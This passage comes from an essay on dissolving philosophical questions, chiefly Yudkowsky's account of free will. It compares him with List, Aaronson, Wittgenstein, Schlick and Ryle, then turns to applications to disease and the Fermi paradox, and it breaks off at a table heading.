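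Cyr and Gilley reply that only one of the two arrangements is the actual one. If the woman's atoms are in arrangement X, she will accept, although she would have declined if they had been in Y. A psychologist who can't tell X from Y doesn't know what she will do, but this ignorance doesn't give the woman a second possible future. They compare the psychologist to someone playing a video game in which two different states of the code would produce the same screen. The player may think that two things could happen next, but the code that is running allows only one. To keep both futures open, List has to ignore some facts about the physical past, so he gives up the fixity of the past after all, without explaining why he is entitled to.

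Yudkowsky could agree with this criticism that List treats a gap in the description as a gap in the world. Both find alternatives in the terms in which an agent deliberates, but List thinks these alternatives exist in the world. Yudkowsky avoids the criticism only because he makes the weaker claim that they exist in the agent's mind.

Wright grants that List's two levels are consistent but doubts that they capture what people ordinarily mean. He imagines someone in London who wonders on Friday whether to visit a friend in Manchester the next day, and then stays at home. If physics had determined that the atoms in this person's body would be in London all weekend, it seems false that the person could have gone, because the trip would have required those atoms to be in Manchester.

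List would say that this mixes the levels, so Wright supports it with a deterministic machine that fires atoms at a slit. A red light comes on if the atom goes through, and a green one if it hits the surrounding surface. Before a firing, we would say that either light could come on. But once a detector has measured the atom's path and shown that it will go through, it seems wrong to insist that the green light could still come on this time.

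Yudkowsky can give an answer that List can't. The detector reduces the probability of green to zero, and probability is the only sense of "could" that applies to a lamp. But the Londoner also has a planner, which marks Manchester as reachable, and the atoms stay in London *because* the Londoner decides to stay. According to *Thou Art Physics*, the decision is part of what the atoms do and doesn't compete with it. Wright would presumably reply that ordinary speakers mean more than this when they say someone could have gone. The surveys don't settle whether he is right.

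### If physics isn't deterministic

Determinism may be false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism*, determinism isn't part of common sense, and people find it hard to take seriously the idea that it might be true. Somebody could therefore object that Yudkowsky shows how to live with a thesis that nobody needs to accept.

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers a kind of freedom that would require people to be physically unpredictable in a strong sense, so that no possible machine could calculate even the odds of what they will do. He calls it "Knightian freedom", after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known odds from uncertainty to which nobody can attach odds. A radioactive atom is unpredictable only in a weaker sense, since physics gives exact odds for its decaying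 within the next hour. Aaronson looks for the source of the stronger unpredictability in the universe's initial conditions rather than its laws, and he remains sceptical of the idea. If it were true, no engineer could predict a person as the engineer on the loading dock predicts the robot.

Yudkowsky had already replied in *Thou Art Physics* that his explanation doesn't depend on which physics is true. If the mind weren't embodied in a brain, it would be embodied in something else, which would still need a way to get from considerations to a decision. Suppose an engineer adds a component to the robot whose output nobody can give odds for. If the component only breaks ties, the program still marks DROP and RAMP as reachable and works out where each leads. If the component can overrule the comparison, the robot will sometimes break its axle for no reason, and it will have less control than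 before. Either way, both actions seem open to the robot for the same reason as before.

So the dissolution doesn't assume determinism, but the reply covers only the feeling of having options. A libertarian wants a choice that nothing earlier determines and that is still the person's own, and the robot with the extra component doesn't prove that such a choice is impossible. An account of intuitions also can't settle Aaronson's question of whether a machine could predict a brain, which physicists and neuroscientists would have to answer.

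### Whether anyone deserves blame

When Werking brought up moral responsibility, Yudkowsky answered that it is "a question of morality" and would take them into a different class of arguments. He wrote that he mainly wanted to save the sensation of freedom.

Some reasons for blaming and punishing people fit his account well. Punishing a thief may deter the thief and others, but only if they consider consequences when they choose, as a planner does. Many people also believe in desert, though, the idea that the thief should suffer blame simply for having done wrong, even if no good comes of it. A planner's labels don't show whether that is true. Wright makes a similar point against List, comparing him to an anthropologist, who can explain an ancient religious practice without justifying it. Explaining why people feel free and why they blame one another likewise doesn't show that the blame is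 ever fair.

Werking tested Yudkowsky's view by imagining that an alien had created him five seconds earlier and given him a desire to pick up an apple, which he then did. He thought this possibility terrifies people, and that they had meant free will to protect them from that sort of vulnerability. Yudkowsky replied that fearing an alien differs from fearing physics because an alien may have further plans for you. He put natural selection somewhere in between, since it gives people impulses that conflict with their own goals but cannot plan. Another commenter found it arbitrary to fear the alien more than physics. Yudkowsky is surely right that the alien is more frightening, but this doesn't settle who is to blame.

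Yudkowsky could reply that freedom and responsibility are separate problems, and Robin Z gave a reason to think so. People seem to be responsible for forgetting an important duty, though nobody chooses to forget. The dissolution also doesn't affect how the law uses the phrase "free will". As one of Werking's critics pointed out, courts annul a contract that someone didn't sign of their own free will. The judge asks whether anyone threatened the signatory, not whether determinism is true. But if free will is the control a person needs to deserve blame, as many philosophers define it, Yudkowsky has set aside the part of the problem they care about most.

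### How to tell when one has finished

In *Dissolving the Question*, Yudkowsky tells readers to treat even a vague dissatisfaction as a warning that they have more to do, and says that truly dissolving a question is "an unmistakable feeling". He compares it to waking up, because people who are awake know it, even though dreamers don't know that they are dreaming. He admits that people may also think they have dissolved a question when they haven't.

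A commenter whom Yudkowsky addressed as Robin objected that if the impression of having finished can be misleading, people who really have finished should realise that and lose their certainty. Yudkowsky replied, "You'd think it would work that way, but it doesn't." He argued that people who are awake know it, even though dreamers wrongly believe they are awake, and he offered a series of bets to anyone who claimed not to know whether they were awake.

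A later reader thought an experiment would show whether one is awake better than "I just know". They would hold their nose and try to breathe through it, which they had always been able to do in dreams but never while awake. The thread also discussed false awakenings, in which people dream that they have woken up in their own bed and feel confident that they are awake. These make the comparison unsuitable for Yudkowsky's purpose, because the feeling of having woken up is part of the dream.

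Yudkowsky may once have wrongly felt that he had dissolved the problem. In his 1997 post *Free will: The Answer*, he wrote "QED" under an argument that didn't explain why several actions seem open to someone who is deciding. His 2008 solution is much better, but feeling that it is complete doesn't rule out another gap.

Even if everyone who finishes has the feeling, it may be weak evidence of having finished. Suppose that one attempt in ten succeeds, and that every success and a third of the failures produce the feeling. Out of 100 attempts, 10 successes and 30 failures will produce it, so someone who has the feeling has a 25% chance of having finished. Under these assumptions, someone who doesn't have it has not finished.

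That second use of the test seems sound, and it worked in the comments on the original essay. One reader proposed that people feel free because they can't model their own choices, but admitted they weren't sure they felt done. They later objected that other people seem free too.

*Executable philosophy* is a later account of Yudkowsky's method on Arbital, a website that explains technical subjects. As a further check, it tells readers to ask whether they think they could write the code for an AI that would be confused in the same way they were.

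The program on the loading dock isn't confused, but an extended version could be. Suppose it marks DROP and RAMP as reachable without recording that it made the marks itself. An engineer tells it that the world is deterministic, and it stores this as "every action except one is impossible". A routine that checks for contradictions now finds that at least one action is marked both reachable and impossible. The program examines the dock, the parcel and its wheels for a fact that would resolve the contradiction, finds none, and reports an open question. If the engineer then gives it a record of where each mark came from, it can determine that "reachable" is about what its commands would do and "impossible" is about which command it will issue. The routine then finds no contradiction, so the program no longer reports an open question.

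Trying to write a program with the same confusion people have is a better test than feeling finished, because someone who feels finished may find that they can't write it, or that what they wrote isn't confused in the same way. The extended program does fairly well on sums. It would find no contradiction in a determined sum because it marks no alternatives there as reachable, and people in the surveys were also less troubled by determined sums than by determined decisions. But people also see resisting ice cream as less possible than giving in, and nothing in the program would produce that difference.

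The check needs to be stricter than Arbital's wording, because whether one *seems* able to write the code is again a question about a feeling. The program also has to become confused for reasons its author can follow, because a single line of code can print "Do I have free will?", and a language model trained on philosophy can write the whole debate without helping anyone understand it better. Even a program that passed would show only one way the confusion could arise, and someone would still have to find out whether the human brain works like that.

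Passing the test would not answer van Inwagen's argument either. An engineer might build a program that reasoned through all seven steps of the consequence argument and was troubled by the result. The engineer could trace exactly how the program reached each step, but would still have to decide whether Rule Beta is valid.

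## What did Wittgenstein mean by making a problem disappear, and what did the rationalists change?

In the early 1890s, while rewriting the theory of mechanics, the physicist Heinrich Hertz proposed ending a question without answering it. People still called the essence of force a mystery, but he pointed out that nobody asks for the essence of gold or velocity, although nobody knows those any better. *Hertz's Mechanics and a Unitary Notion of Force* quotes his explanation at length. Hertz thought people are satisfied with the word "gold" because the many connections they make between it and other terms don't conflict. They have gathered more connections around "force" than they can reconcile, so they have a vague feeling that something is wrong and express it by asking what force really is.

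Hertz thought physicists should remove the contradictions in their idea of force rather than gather more facts about it, which would only add more connections. The question would still have no answer, he wrote, "but our minds, no longer vexed, will cease to ask illegitimate questions".

Hertz's example was a stone swung in a circle on a string. The hand pulls the stone inwards, so by Newton's third law the stone must pull the hand outwards equally hard. Textbooks explained the outward pull as centrifugal force. Hertz objected that centrifugal force is only the stone's inertia, its tendency to keep moving in a straight line, which the calculation already includes as the stone's mass. He suspected that Newton's laws contain two slightly different ideas of force. In the first two laws a force acts on one body and causes its motion, while in the third it always connects two bodies. Hertz spent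 the last four years of his life rebuilding mechanics to avoid this confusion.

Many readers weren't convinced. The physicist George Francis FitzGerald thought Hertz had misunderstood the third law, though Hertz's discussion of the stone suggests he understood it well. A more serious difficulty is that Hertz treated the essence of electricity as the same sort of question. In 1897, three years after Hertz's death, J. J. Thomson discovered the electron. Nobody would have found it by removing contradictions, so people who felt they were missing something about electricity were at least partly right. The same difficulty came up with the bleggs, since a confused person and an ignorant one can ask the same question.

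Ludwig Wittgenstein read Hertz as a teenager. Janik (2001), in *From Logic to Animality or How Wittgenstein Used Otto Weininger*, describes Wittgenstein's later work on the nature of philosophy as virtually a commentary on Hertz's introduction.

### Questions that nobody has given a meaning

In remark 4.003 of his first book, the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), Wittgenstein claims that most of what philosophers have asked and asserted is "not false but senseless", because they don't understand the logic of their own language. He thinks we can't answer such questions and can only show that they have no sense. His example is the question of whether the good is more or less identical than the beautiful. It resembles the question of whether gold is heavier than lead, but nobody has explained what it would mean for one thing to be more identical than another.

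Elsewhere in the *Tractatus*, Wittgenstein considers the sentence "Socrates is identical". The word "identical" is used to identify one thing with another, but no one has given it a meaning as an adjective like "tall". The sentence is allowed, and a speaker could give "identical" such a meaning. The fault is that people may believe they have already done so.

In remark 6.5 he generalises this to the claim that people can answer any question they can ask. He grants that people would feel the problems of life remained untouched even if scientists had answered every possible scientific question. But no question would then be left, he writes, and "just this is the answer". In 6.521 he adds that people see the solution to the problem of life in the vanishing of the problem. He thinks this may be why those who come to see the meaning of life after long doubt can't say what it is.

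The general claim is close to Yudkowsky's sign of a wrong question, which is that you can't imagine any state of the world that would answer it. But Yudkowsky would hardly be satisfied if someone stopped asking the question and couldn't say why. He wants that person to be able to write down the steps that led to the question.

Nir (2021), in *The Tractatus and the Riddles of Philosophy*, explains the method by comparing philosophical problems to riddles. You solve a riddle by changing how you use a word, not by learning a new fact. If someone asks what has many keys and opens no doors, you already know that pianos have keys, and only need to stop thinking of metal ones. In Nir's reading, Wittgenstein thought that philosophers' riddles, unlike ordinary ones, have no solution.

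Wittgenstein mentions free will briefly in the *Tractatus* and does not treat it as a riddle. He writes that the freedom of the will consists in the fact that nobody can know future actions now. His reason is that no event follows logically from an earlier one, and he seems to count only what follows logically as knowledge of the future. By this standard, the engineer on the loading dock doesn't know that the robot will take the ramp, and nobody knows that the sun will rise. If freedom is only this, people are no freer than the weather. His later approach to philosophical problems gave him better things to say about free will.

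### How can anyone measure time?

After the *Tractatus*, Wittgenstein left philosophy for most of a decade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwig Wittgenstein* describes the usual division of his work into an early period, represented by the *Tractatus*, and a later one in which he criticised all traditional philosophy, including his own book. Some recent scholars see more unity in his thought. His later approach is easiest to follow in an example from the Blue Book, notes he dictated to Cambridge students in the early 1930s.

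People measure time every day, but Saint Augustine asked how this is possible. He reasoned that nobody can measure the past, because it has gone, the future, because it hasn't come yet, or the present, because it has no length.

Wittgenstein traces Augustine's puzzle about measuring time to the word "measure". If you watch a moving belt through a narrow slit, you can never hold a ruler against two marks on it at once, because the first has gone past by the time the second reaches the slit. Augustine thinks of an hour as if it were a stretch of this belt, with the present as the slit.

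But people time a lecture by looking at a clock when it starts and again when it ends. If the clock shows 10:00 and then 10:50, they say the lecture lasted fifty minutes, and they never need its beginning and end to be present together. Augustine took a rule that holds for planks, that you can measure only what is in front of you, and applied it to time, which people measure differently. Once he sees that "measure" follows different rules in the two cases, he no longer has an argument that measuring time is impossible.

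Wittgenstein also describes how people make such puzzles worse. They ask "What is time?", which sounds like a request for a definition. Somebody proposes that time is the motion of the heavenly bodies, others notice that this is wrong, and everyone starts looking for a better definition. He compares them to people whose indigestion feels like hunger but can't be relieved by eating. The lack of a definition doesn't by itself explain their puzzlement, since nobody is puzzled by the lack of a definition of "chair".

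Wittgenstein returned to Augustine in the *Philosophical Investigations*, which appeared in 1953, two years after Wittgenstein's death. Augustine had said that he knew what time was as long as nobody asked him. Wittgenstein points out that no one could say this about the specific gravity of hydrogen, because someone who can't give the figure doesn't know it. Augustine already had the knowledge he needed and had to remind himself of it.

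Wittgenstein draws general conclusions from such cases. In section 109 he writes that philosophical problems are not empirical, and that philosophers solve them by arranging what people have always known. Philosophers must therefore "do away with all explanation" and put description in its place. In section 119 he says that philosophy uncovers plain nonsense and the bumps people get by running up against the limits of language. In section 133 he says that the complete clarity he seeks only means that the philosophical problems should completely disappear. In section 255 he compares a philosopher's treatment of a question to the treatment of an illness. Child (2018) sees a significant parallel between the *Investigations* and the *Tractatus*, since in both Wittgenstein wants to show that the problems were never genuine rather than solve them with a theory.

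The treatment of time works well, but it removes only one argument. A person who knows how to time a lecture might still ask whether the past exists, or why clocks on fast-moving aircraft run slow, which physicists had to discover. Wittgenstein would probably not have minded, because he says in section 133 that he is solving several problems rather than a single one.

### How seriously should one take the talk of therapy?

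In section 133 Wittgenstein also says that philosophy has no single method, but different methods, "like different therapies". Many philosophers now call his later work therapeutic, though they disagree about how literally to take the comparison.

*On Wittgenstein's Comparison of Philosophical Methods to Therapies* (2015) argues against taking the comparison too literally. In the original German, Wittgenstein calls the methods therapies "as it were", and a question can't be an illness. The paper also argues that non-philosophers can be patients too. During the Second World War, for instance, Wittgenstein helped doctors clarify what they meant by "shock". Philosophical treatment removes a question but not the tendency to ask such questions, much as people who recover from a cold can still catch another.

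Read and Hutchinson, in *Therapy*, take the comparison much more seriously. They quote a text Wittgenstein dictated for the philosopher Moritz Schlick, in which he says his method resembles psychoanalysis in a certain sense, because a hidden simile becomes harmless once somebody puts it into words. They think the resemblance matters because the person being diagnosed decides whether the diagnosis is right. On this reading, nobody can establish that Augustine confused time with a moving belt unless he acknowledges that he was thinking that way.

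This would rule out much of what Yudkowsky does. He thinks a diagram with separate arrows from "Me" and "Physics" influences people who would never defend it, so his diagnosis could be correct even if they all denied it. The same applies to Byrnes. When some of his readers didn't recognise the inner self he described, he took their denials as evidence about how much people vary, whereas Read and Hutchinson would conclude that the diagnosis was wrong for those readers.

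Requiring a person's consent to an explanation makes sense if the aim is to free them from a puzzle, since an explanation they reject won't help them. But consent seems too weak as a test of truth, because people sometimes accept a flattering account of their own thinking and reject an accurate one. Wittgenstein scorned Freud's claim to have a scientific theory of the mind, although psychoanalysts also relied on what their patients would acknowledge.

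Scholars also disagree about whether Wittgenstein had one idea of therapy or two. Spiegel (2026) argues for two in *Two Types of Philosophical Therapy*. If the *Tractatus* is therapeutic, its readers treat themselves by working through the book and then recognising its sentences as nonsense. In the later work, one voice diagnoses another and meets resistance, as an analyst does. Spiegel thinks Wittgenstein probably began reading Freud seriously around 1919, after finishing the *Tractatus*. The main evidence for this date is a report that cites no source, but Spiegel's reading of the texts doesn't depend on it.

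Main (2025), in *The Other Side of the Limit*, also takes the comparison with psychoanalysis seriously, but concludes that the therapy consists of arguments and that it doesn't bring philosophy to an end. The example of time supports the first conclusion. Augustine's reasoning depends on the premise that you can measure only what is in front of you, and Wittgenstein gives a reason to reject that premise for time. A reader can follow this argument without thinking of Augustine as ill.

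### A better system in place of the old one

Kuusela, in *On Wittgenstein's and Carnap's Conceptions of the Dissolution of Philosophical Problems*, argues that for Wittgenstein, dissolving a problem always involved offering a better way to think, so it was not purely destructive.

Kuusela contrasts Wittgenstein with Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to eliminate metaphysics by logical analysis. Martin Heidegger had written about "the nothing" as if "nothing" were a name, and had also used it as a verb. Carnap argued that these sentences broke the rules of logical syntax and were therefore meaningless. He granted that people can give words new uses, but inferred that Heidegger hadn't meant to, because Heidegger used "nothing" in the ordinary way elsewhere in the same article. Kuusela objects that this doesn't follow, since a writer can use a word normally in one sentence and in a new way in the next.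 Carnap also offered no better way to think about nothingness.

Wittgenstein, by contrast, imagined an ascetic who stands groaning with a heavy ball above his head until someone tells him to drop it. Wittgenstein says the man didn't drop it sooner because he was trying to fit himself to a false system. The man grows calm when he sees another system that excludes whatever made him uneasy, and Wittgenstein finds this somewhat like the arrival of Copernicus's system in astronomy. *Dissolution of philosophical problems and the transformation of thinking* (Kuusela, 2023) extends this reading to Wittgenstein's later work and argues against Read, who thinks Wittgenstein wanted to liberate people from philosophical views without committing them to any view as more correct.

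Kuusela's reading fits the examples better than the purely negative one. Hertz told physicists that their question was illegitimate, but he also spent four years constructing an alternative. Augustine starts with one rule for measuring and ends up with separate rules for planks and lectures. Kuusela's reading also brings Wittgenstein closer to Yudkowsky, who gives people the idea of a planner to replace that of a self that competes with physics. Both would think that telling someone "free will" is a meaningless phrase, and stopping there, leaves the work unfinished.

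### Schlick on laws, Ryle on the will

Some philosophers close to Wittgenstein treated free will itself this way. Schlick led the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists that included Carnap, and often met Wittgenstein. In a 1930 book on ethics, he called free will a pseudo-problem and thought it a scandal that philosophers were still writing about it.

Schlick argues that people confuse two meanings of "law". The laws of a state command and threaten people, so they can compel people to act against their wishes. A law of nature only describes what happens. Kepler's laws don't force the planets along their orbits, and a psychological law wouldn't force anybody to want anything. People who confuse the two meanings hear that laws govern human choices, imagine being compelled, and conclude that freedom requires an exemption from those laws. Schlick replies that the opposite of freedom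 is compulsion, while the opposite of causation is chance. In his view, the feeling of freedom is the knowledge of having acted on one's own desires, and has nothing to do with a lack of causes.

Wittgenstein made a similar point in a lecture on free will that survives in a student's notes. He said that regularity in human decisions would be no reason to call them unfree, and that people think otherwise because they imagine a law of nature as rails that force things along.

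Schlick's point also affects van Inwagen's argument, which relies on the claim that nobody has a choice about the laws of nature. This claim seems obvious if the laws make things happen. It's less obvious if they only describe everything that ever happens, because that includes human choices, so the laws may depend partly on what people choose. But many philosophers think laws do more than describe, so Schlick's solution depends on a disputed view of laws.

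Schlick's treatment is perhaps the closest to Yudkowsky's of all the older ones by philosophers. He accepts that people are free, identifies a mistake and says where it comes from. But he traces the mistake only to the ambiguity of the word "law". He doesn't explain what happens in a woman's mind when both accepting and declining a job seem open to her before she has acted on any desire. His diagnosis also implies that speakers of a language with unrelated words for the two kinds of law should find determinism less threatening, but he didn't test this.

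The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave another well-known diagnosis in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). A visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories, and then asks where the University is. Ryle calls this a category mistake, because the visitor takes the University to be one more building, when it is the way the buildings he has seen are organised. Yudkowsky's example of the hand and its fingers makes the same point. Ryle thought people made the same mistake when they treated the mind as a ghostly thing inside the body, working alongside its physical machinery.

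Ryle applied this to the will. Philosophers had supposed that a voluntary action begins with an inner act of willing, or volition, which sets the body moving. Ryle remarked that nobody reports performing five quick volitions before lunch. He also asked whether a volition is itself voluntary. If it isn't, it seems odd that a volition should make the action voluntary. If it is, another volition must come before it, and another before that, without end.

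He might have raised a similar objection to Yudkowsky's planner. He argued elsewhere in the book that acting intelligently can't always require planning first, because planning can itself be done intelligently or stupidly, so intelligent planning would need an earlier plan, and so on. The loading dock robot shows how to answer him. Its program compares two results without first planning how to compare them, and no single line of it is intelligent. The regress arises only if each part of a process needs the ability that the whole process explains. This answer was harder to see before people had written programs that search for plans.

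### What would each say the other has missed?

Yudkowsky and Wittgenstein agree that some questions arise from confusion, and that a person who fully sees the confusion will stop asking. But Yudkowsky also wants explanation and reduction, while Wittgenstein wants only a description of how people use their words. Wittgenstein excludes explanation altogether in section 109, and in the Blue Book he writes that "it can never be our job to reduce anything to anything" and blames metaphysics on philosophers' wish to imitate science.

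Yudkowsky could object that Wittgenstein breaks his own rule by making a claim about causes, and then leaves the cause unexplained. Wittgenstein says the puzzle about time is hard because an analogy in language can fascinate people. But fascination is no better understood than the instinct for arguing about words, which Yudkowsky rejected as an explanation, so he would want the fascination broken into parts.

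One could try this for Augustine's puzzle about measuring time. Suppose a mind has a single procedure for measuring things, which begins by checking that both ends of the thing are present. A lecture fails the check, so the mind concludes that nobody can measure lectures. But it also remembers that yesterday's lecture lasted fifty minutes. Because it has no record that the check was designed for objects like planks, it attributes the contradiction to time. An experimenter could test this account by teaching people a new word that applies only to timing things, and seeing whether Augustine's argument still bothers them when it is restated with that word.

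Wittgenstein would reply that even if the experiment failed, the puzzle about time wouldn't come back. In the Blue Book he distinguishes the cause of what someone does from their reason for doing it. Other people can only conjecture the cause from experience, but the person can give the reason without any experiment. Augustine has to see which rule he was relying on, and he can do that without knowing anything about his brain.

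This seems right for someone who only wants to stop being puzzled, and it applies to part of Yudkowsky's solution. Anybody can tell his two senses of "could" apart, and the distinction would still be valid if psychologists found no planner in the brain. His claims about planning are less secure, because people's quick judgements of what is possible don't fit them very well.

Wittgenstein would also worry that a new theory can create new puzzles. He imagines scientists who decide to call a decayed tooth that doesn't hurt "unconscious toothache". There's nothing wrong with this as a way of speaking, but people may think the scientists have discovered a strange new kind of pain, or wonder how such a thing is possible. "Your brain labels the action as reachable" can cause the same confusion. Brains don't contain literal labels, so the phrase must be shorthand for a process, and a reader might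 be impressed by it without being able to say what the process is. Yudkowsky's demand for a procedure that someone could write helps to prevent this.

Wittgenstein also criticized what he called the "craving for generality". He describes a host who spends half an hour expecting a guest. The host may look at his diary, set out two cups, wonder whether the guest smokes, and begin to feel impatient, but no single thing happens in every case of expecting a guest. Deciding may be similar. A woman who spends a week on a job offer, a driver who brakes for a dog, and a man who finds he has already said yes may share no mental procedure. Yudkowsky starts from a single kind of planner, which fits the woman best.

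But description leaves some things out. If philosophical confusion comes from language, we would expect it to vary between languages. The survey of twenty countries found fairly similar judgements about responsibility almost everywhere. This is weak evidence against a purely linguistic source, although different languages might share the misleading analogies. Yudkowsky's network for bleggs could also end up with an unsettled central unit without having any word for the category. And somebody who wants to build a mind still has to decide what the program will do after the puzzle goes away.

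The two methods therefore suit somewhat different purposes. Describing how words are used can be enough to stop a puzzle from troubling someone, while explaining why the puzzle arises may also predict who will be troubled, and by what. Such predictions need evidence, though, and much of what Yudkowsky had when he wrote was only a plausible design.

### Where Yudkowsky got the idea

The resemblance to Wittgenstein doesn't show that Yudkowsky learned from him. In *Dissolving the Question*, Yudkowsky credits the heuristics and biases programme, the research on systematic errors of judgement that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began around 1970. In one of their studies, most people thought that K is more common as the first letter of English words than as the third, although the reverse is true. It is easier to think of words by their first letter, so the mistake suggests that people judge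 how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A correct answer would have revealed much less. Yudkowsky took from this the idea that errors are good evidence of the procedures behind them, and asked what sort of mind would make the mistake of arguing about the tree. His other main source is Jaynes, for the mind projection fallacy, and neither source leads back to Wittgenstein.

Several earlier books come much closer than Wittgenstein to Yudkowsky's account of free will. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter compares a marble rolling down a bumpy hill, a pocket calculator, a chess program and robots in a maze, and asks which of them makes choices. He thinks the answer depends on whether people can identify with a high-level description of what the system is doing, not on whether the system is deterministic. He attributes the feeling of free will to a balance between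 self-knowledge and self-ignorance. One LessWrong reader thought Yudkowsky's phrase about how an algorithm feels from inside had its roots in this book.

In *Elbow Room* (1984), Daniel Dennett says that determinism frightens people partly because they imagine it as a hostile agent, such as an invisible jailer, a puppeteer or a wicked neurosurgeon. He then asks how an engineer would build a robot that deliberates, and argues that it would have to treat some things as settled and others as up to it. Dennett wrote his doctoral thesis under Ryle, and Yudkowsky credited Dennett in 2007 with an idea about religious belief, so some of Ryle's influence may have reached Yudkowsky through Dennett. But that credit doesn't show that Yudkowsky drew on Dennett for other subjects.

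Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006) is probably the nearest precedent. Drescher, who trained in AI at MIT, describes a deterministic machine that works out what would follow from each action it could take, then takes the one with the best result. He argues that deliberation isn't futile just because nobody can alter the outcome. His machine is very close to the robot on the loading dock. McCarthy had published a similar mechanism in 2002. Yudkowsky first attempted the problem in 1997, but without a planner, and his later posts appeared in 2008. The dates are consistent with borrowing, but equally consistent with several people who knew how planning programs work reaching the same idea independently.

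In a 2011 post, Luke Muehlhauser, who became head of MIRI later that year, compared LessWrong with academic philosophy. He argued that the forum's standard views belonged to a movement that went back half a century to W. V. Quine, who thought philosophy was continuous with science. In the comments, he named *Good and Real* as a philosophy book that could just as well have been a series of LessWrong posts.

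Yudkowsky replied that the shared assumptions were unimportant. He considered the forum's position to be that particular cognitive algorithms produce the debate about free will, not that a supernatural kind of free will should be rejected. He compared philosophers who merely agreed with the general idea to people who accept evolution without doing any evolutionary biology, and he asked for one question that these philosophers had dissolved into an algorithm.

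Muehlhauser pointed to Eric Schwitzgebel's work on how introspection misleads philosophers. Another commenter suggested Sarah-Jane Leslie, who studies sentences such as "Tigers eat people". People accept this sentence although most tigers never eat anyone, just as they accept that peacocks have colourful tails although the females don't. Leslie uses evidence from cognitive science to explain what such sentences mean. Her work is a better answer than Yudkowsky seemed to expect from his challenge, since it traces a philosophical puzzle to the way people generalise, but it doesn't include a procedure that someone could program.

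In December 2012 Muehlhauser went further and proposed that philosophy students should learn from Kahneman and from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies causation, instead of from Plato and Kant. The precedents for Yudkowsky's treatment of free will give this proposal some support. McCarthy, Hofstadter and Drescher all came to the problem from computing or AI, and Dennett, the only academic philosopher of the four, approached it by asking how to build a robot. These precedents also make Yudkowsky's account less original than his reply to Muehlhauser implied.

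## Which other questions have been treated this way, and with what success?

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, applied Yudkowsky's method to medicine in *Diseased thinking* (2010), a LessWrong post about what counts as a disease. He imagines a very obese woman, Sandy, who asks for advice. Her husband says she should stop eating like a pig. Her doctor says obesity is mostly genetic, and recommends a diet pill and a consultation about surgery. The husband then accuses the doctor of absolving Sandy of responsibility, and the doctor accuses the husband of not knowing what causes obesity. People quarrel in the same way over alcoholism, compulsive gambling and attention deficit disorder, and often think the answer depends on whether the condition is really a disease.

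Alexander lists six features that people expect a disease to have. Cancer has all of them, but obesity has only some.

| Feature people expect | Cancer | Obesity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| has biological causes | yes | more or less |
| is involuntary and immune to willpower | yes | hard to argue |
| is rare | yes | hard to argue |
| is unpleasant | yes | more or less |
| is discrete, so that people clearly have it or don't | yes | hard to argue |
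| responds to treatments such as drugs or radiation | yes | more or less |

Like "blegg" in Yudkowsky's factory, the word "disease" is useful because the features it covers usually occur together. When they don't, the central unit, which stands for the category, stays unsettled. Alexander thinks that once you know which of the features obesity has, there is no further fact about whether it is really a disease.

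People still have practical reasons for asking whether obesity is a disease. They tend to sympathise with someone who has a disease and to blame someone who has a bad habit. They also accept medicine for a disease but see a pill for a bad habit as cheating. Alexander had talked to doctors who were uncomfortable suggesting gastric bypass surgery, even to patients who needed it, because they thought it wrong to treat a problem of character with medicine. So "Is obesity a disease?" is a disguised query about whether to blame Sandy and whether to let her have treatment.

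Alexander tries to answer both without using the word. On blame, he points out that laziness and brain tumours are both biological, but only laziness responds to a telling-off. He therefore recommends condemning people for a condition only if this reduces it enough to be worth the hurt feelings. On treatment, he sees no reason to refuse people anything that works. Some object that an easy cure stops patients from learning responsibility. He replies that if they valued that lesson so highly, they would want to addict schoolchildren to heroin so that the children could learn it by quitting.

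This leaves a choice of policy. Suppose relatives scold 100 obese people, and three lose weight while the other 97 only become miserable. Two people could accept these figures and everything in the table, and still disagree about whether the scolding was worthwhile. But they would now know that they disagreed about how much misery to accept for how much weight loss, which a medical definition can't settle.

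Alexander's rule for blame assumes that only consequences can justify blaming anyone, and he admits that most people would reject the philosophy behind it. But his treatment of the word "disease" doesn't depend on that rule. Someone who thinks people can deserve blame regardless of the consequences will want to know how much control Sandy has over her weight, and can investigate that without deciding whether obesity is a disease.

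Nobody can drop the word altogether, though, because someone has to decide which conditions insurers will pay to treat. In *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*, a later argument with the economist Bryan Caplan, Alexander recalled his view that an apolitical classification of mental disorders is somewhere between undesirable and impossible, as one would expect if the classification is partly a decision about how to treat people.

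The hidden-cause objection to the blegg applies here too. Alexander includes chronic fatigue among his marginal conditions, and a patient who asks whether it is really a disease may want to know whether doctors have missed a physical cause, which is a question with an answer. Many doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found in the 1980s that a bacterium causes most of them. A table of familiar features wouldn't have revealed the bacterium, so the method works only when the person asking isn't asking about an undiscovered cause.

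### Where are the aliens?

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, use the word "dissolving" for a different operation. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where all the aliens were. The galaxy has so many stars that civilisations should be common even if each star has only a small chance of producing one, yet nobody has seen any sign of them. People usually discuss this using the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins, and how many years a civilisation stays detectable. Most people enter a single best guess for each factor.

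A simplified example shows what is wrong with this. Suppose a star produces a civilisation only if nine things happen, and the best guess for the probability of each is 0.1. Multiplying them gives one chance in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the probability of finding none would be about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

But suppose nobody knows the nine probabilities, and each could equally well be anything from 0 to 0.2. The average of each is still 0.1, and the expected number of civilisations is still 100. Yet when Sandberg and colleagues drew the nine values at random many times, the galaxy came out empty 21.45% of the time. If all nine are 0.05, for instance, the expected number falls to about 0.2, and the galaxy is probably empty. The average stays at 100 because other draws give a very large number of civilisations.

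They then did this for the Drake equation in two ways, first by combining values from the published literature at random, and then by using their own judgement of how uncertain scientists should be about each factor. The greatest uncertainty is about how often life begins, and their distribution for that rate has a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Finally, they took into account that nobody has detected aliens.

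| Method | Probability that we are alone in the galaxy | Probability that we are alone in the observable universe |
| --- | --- | --- |
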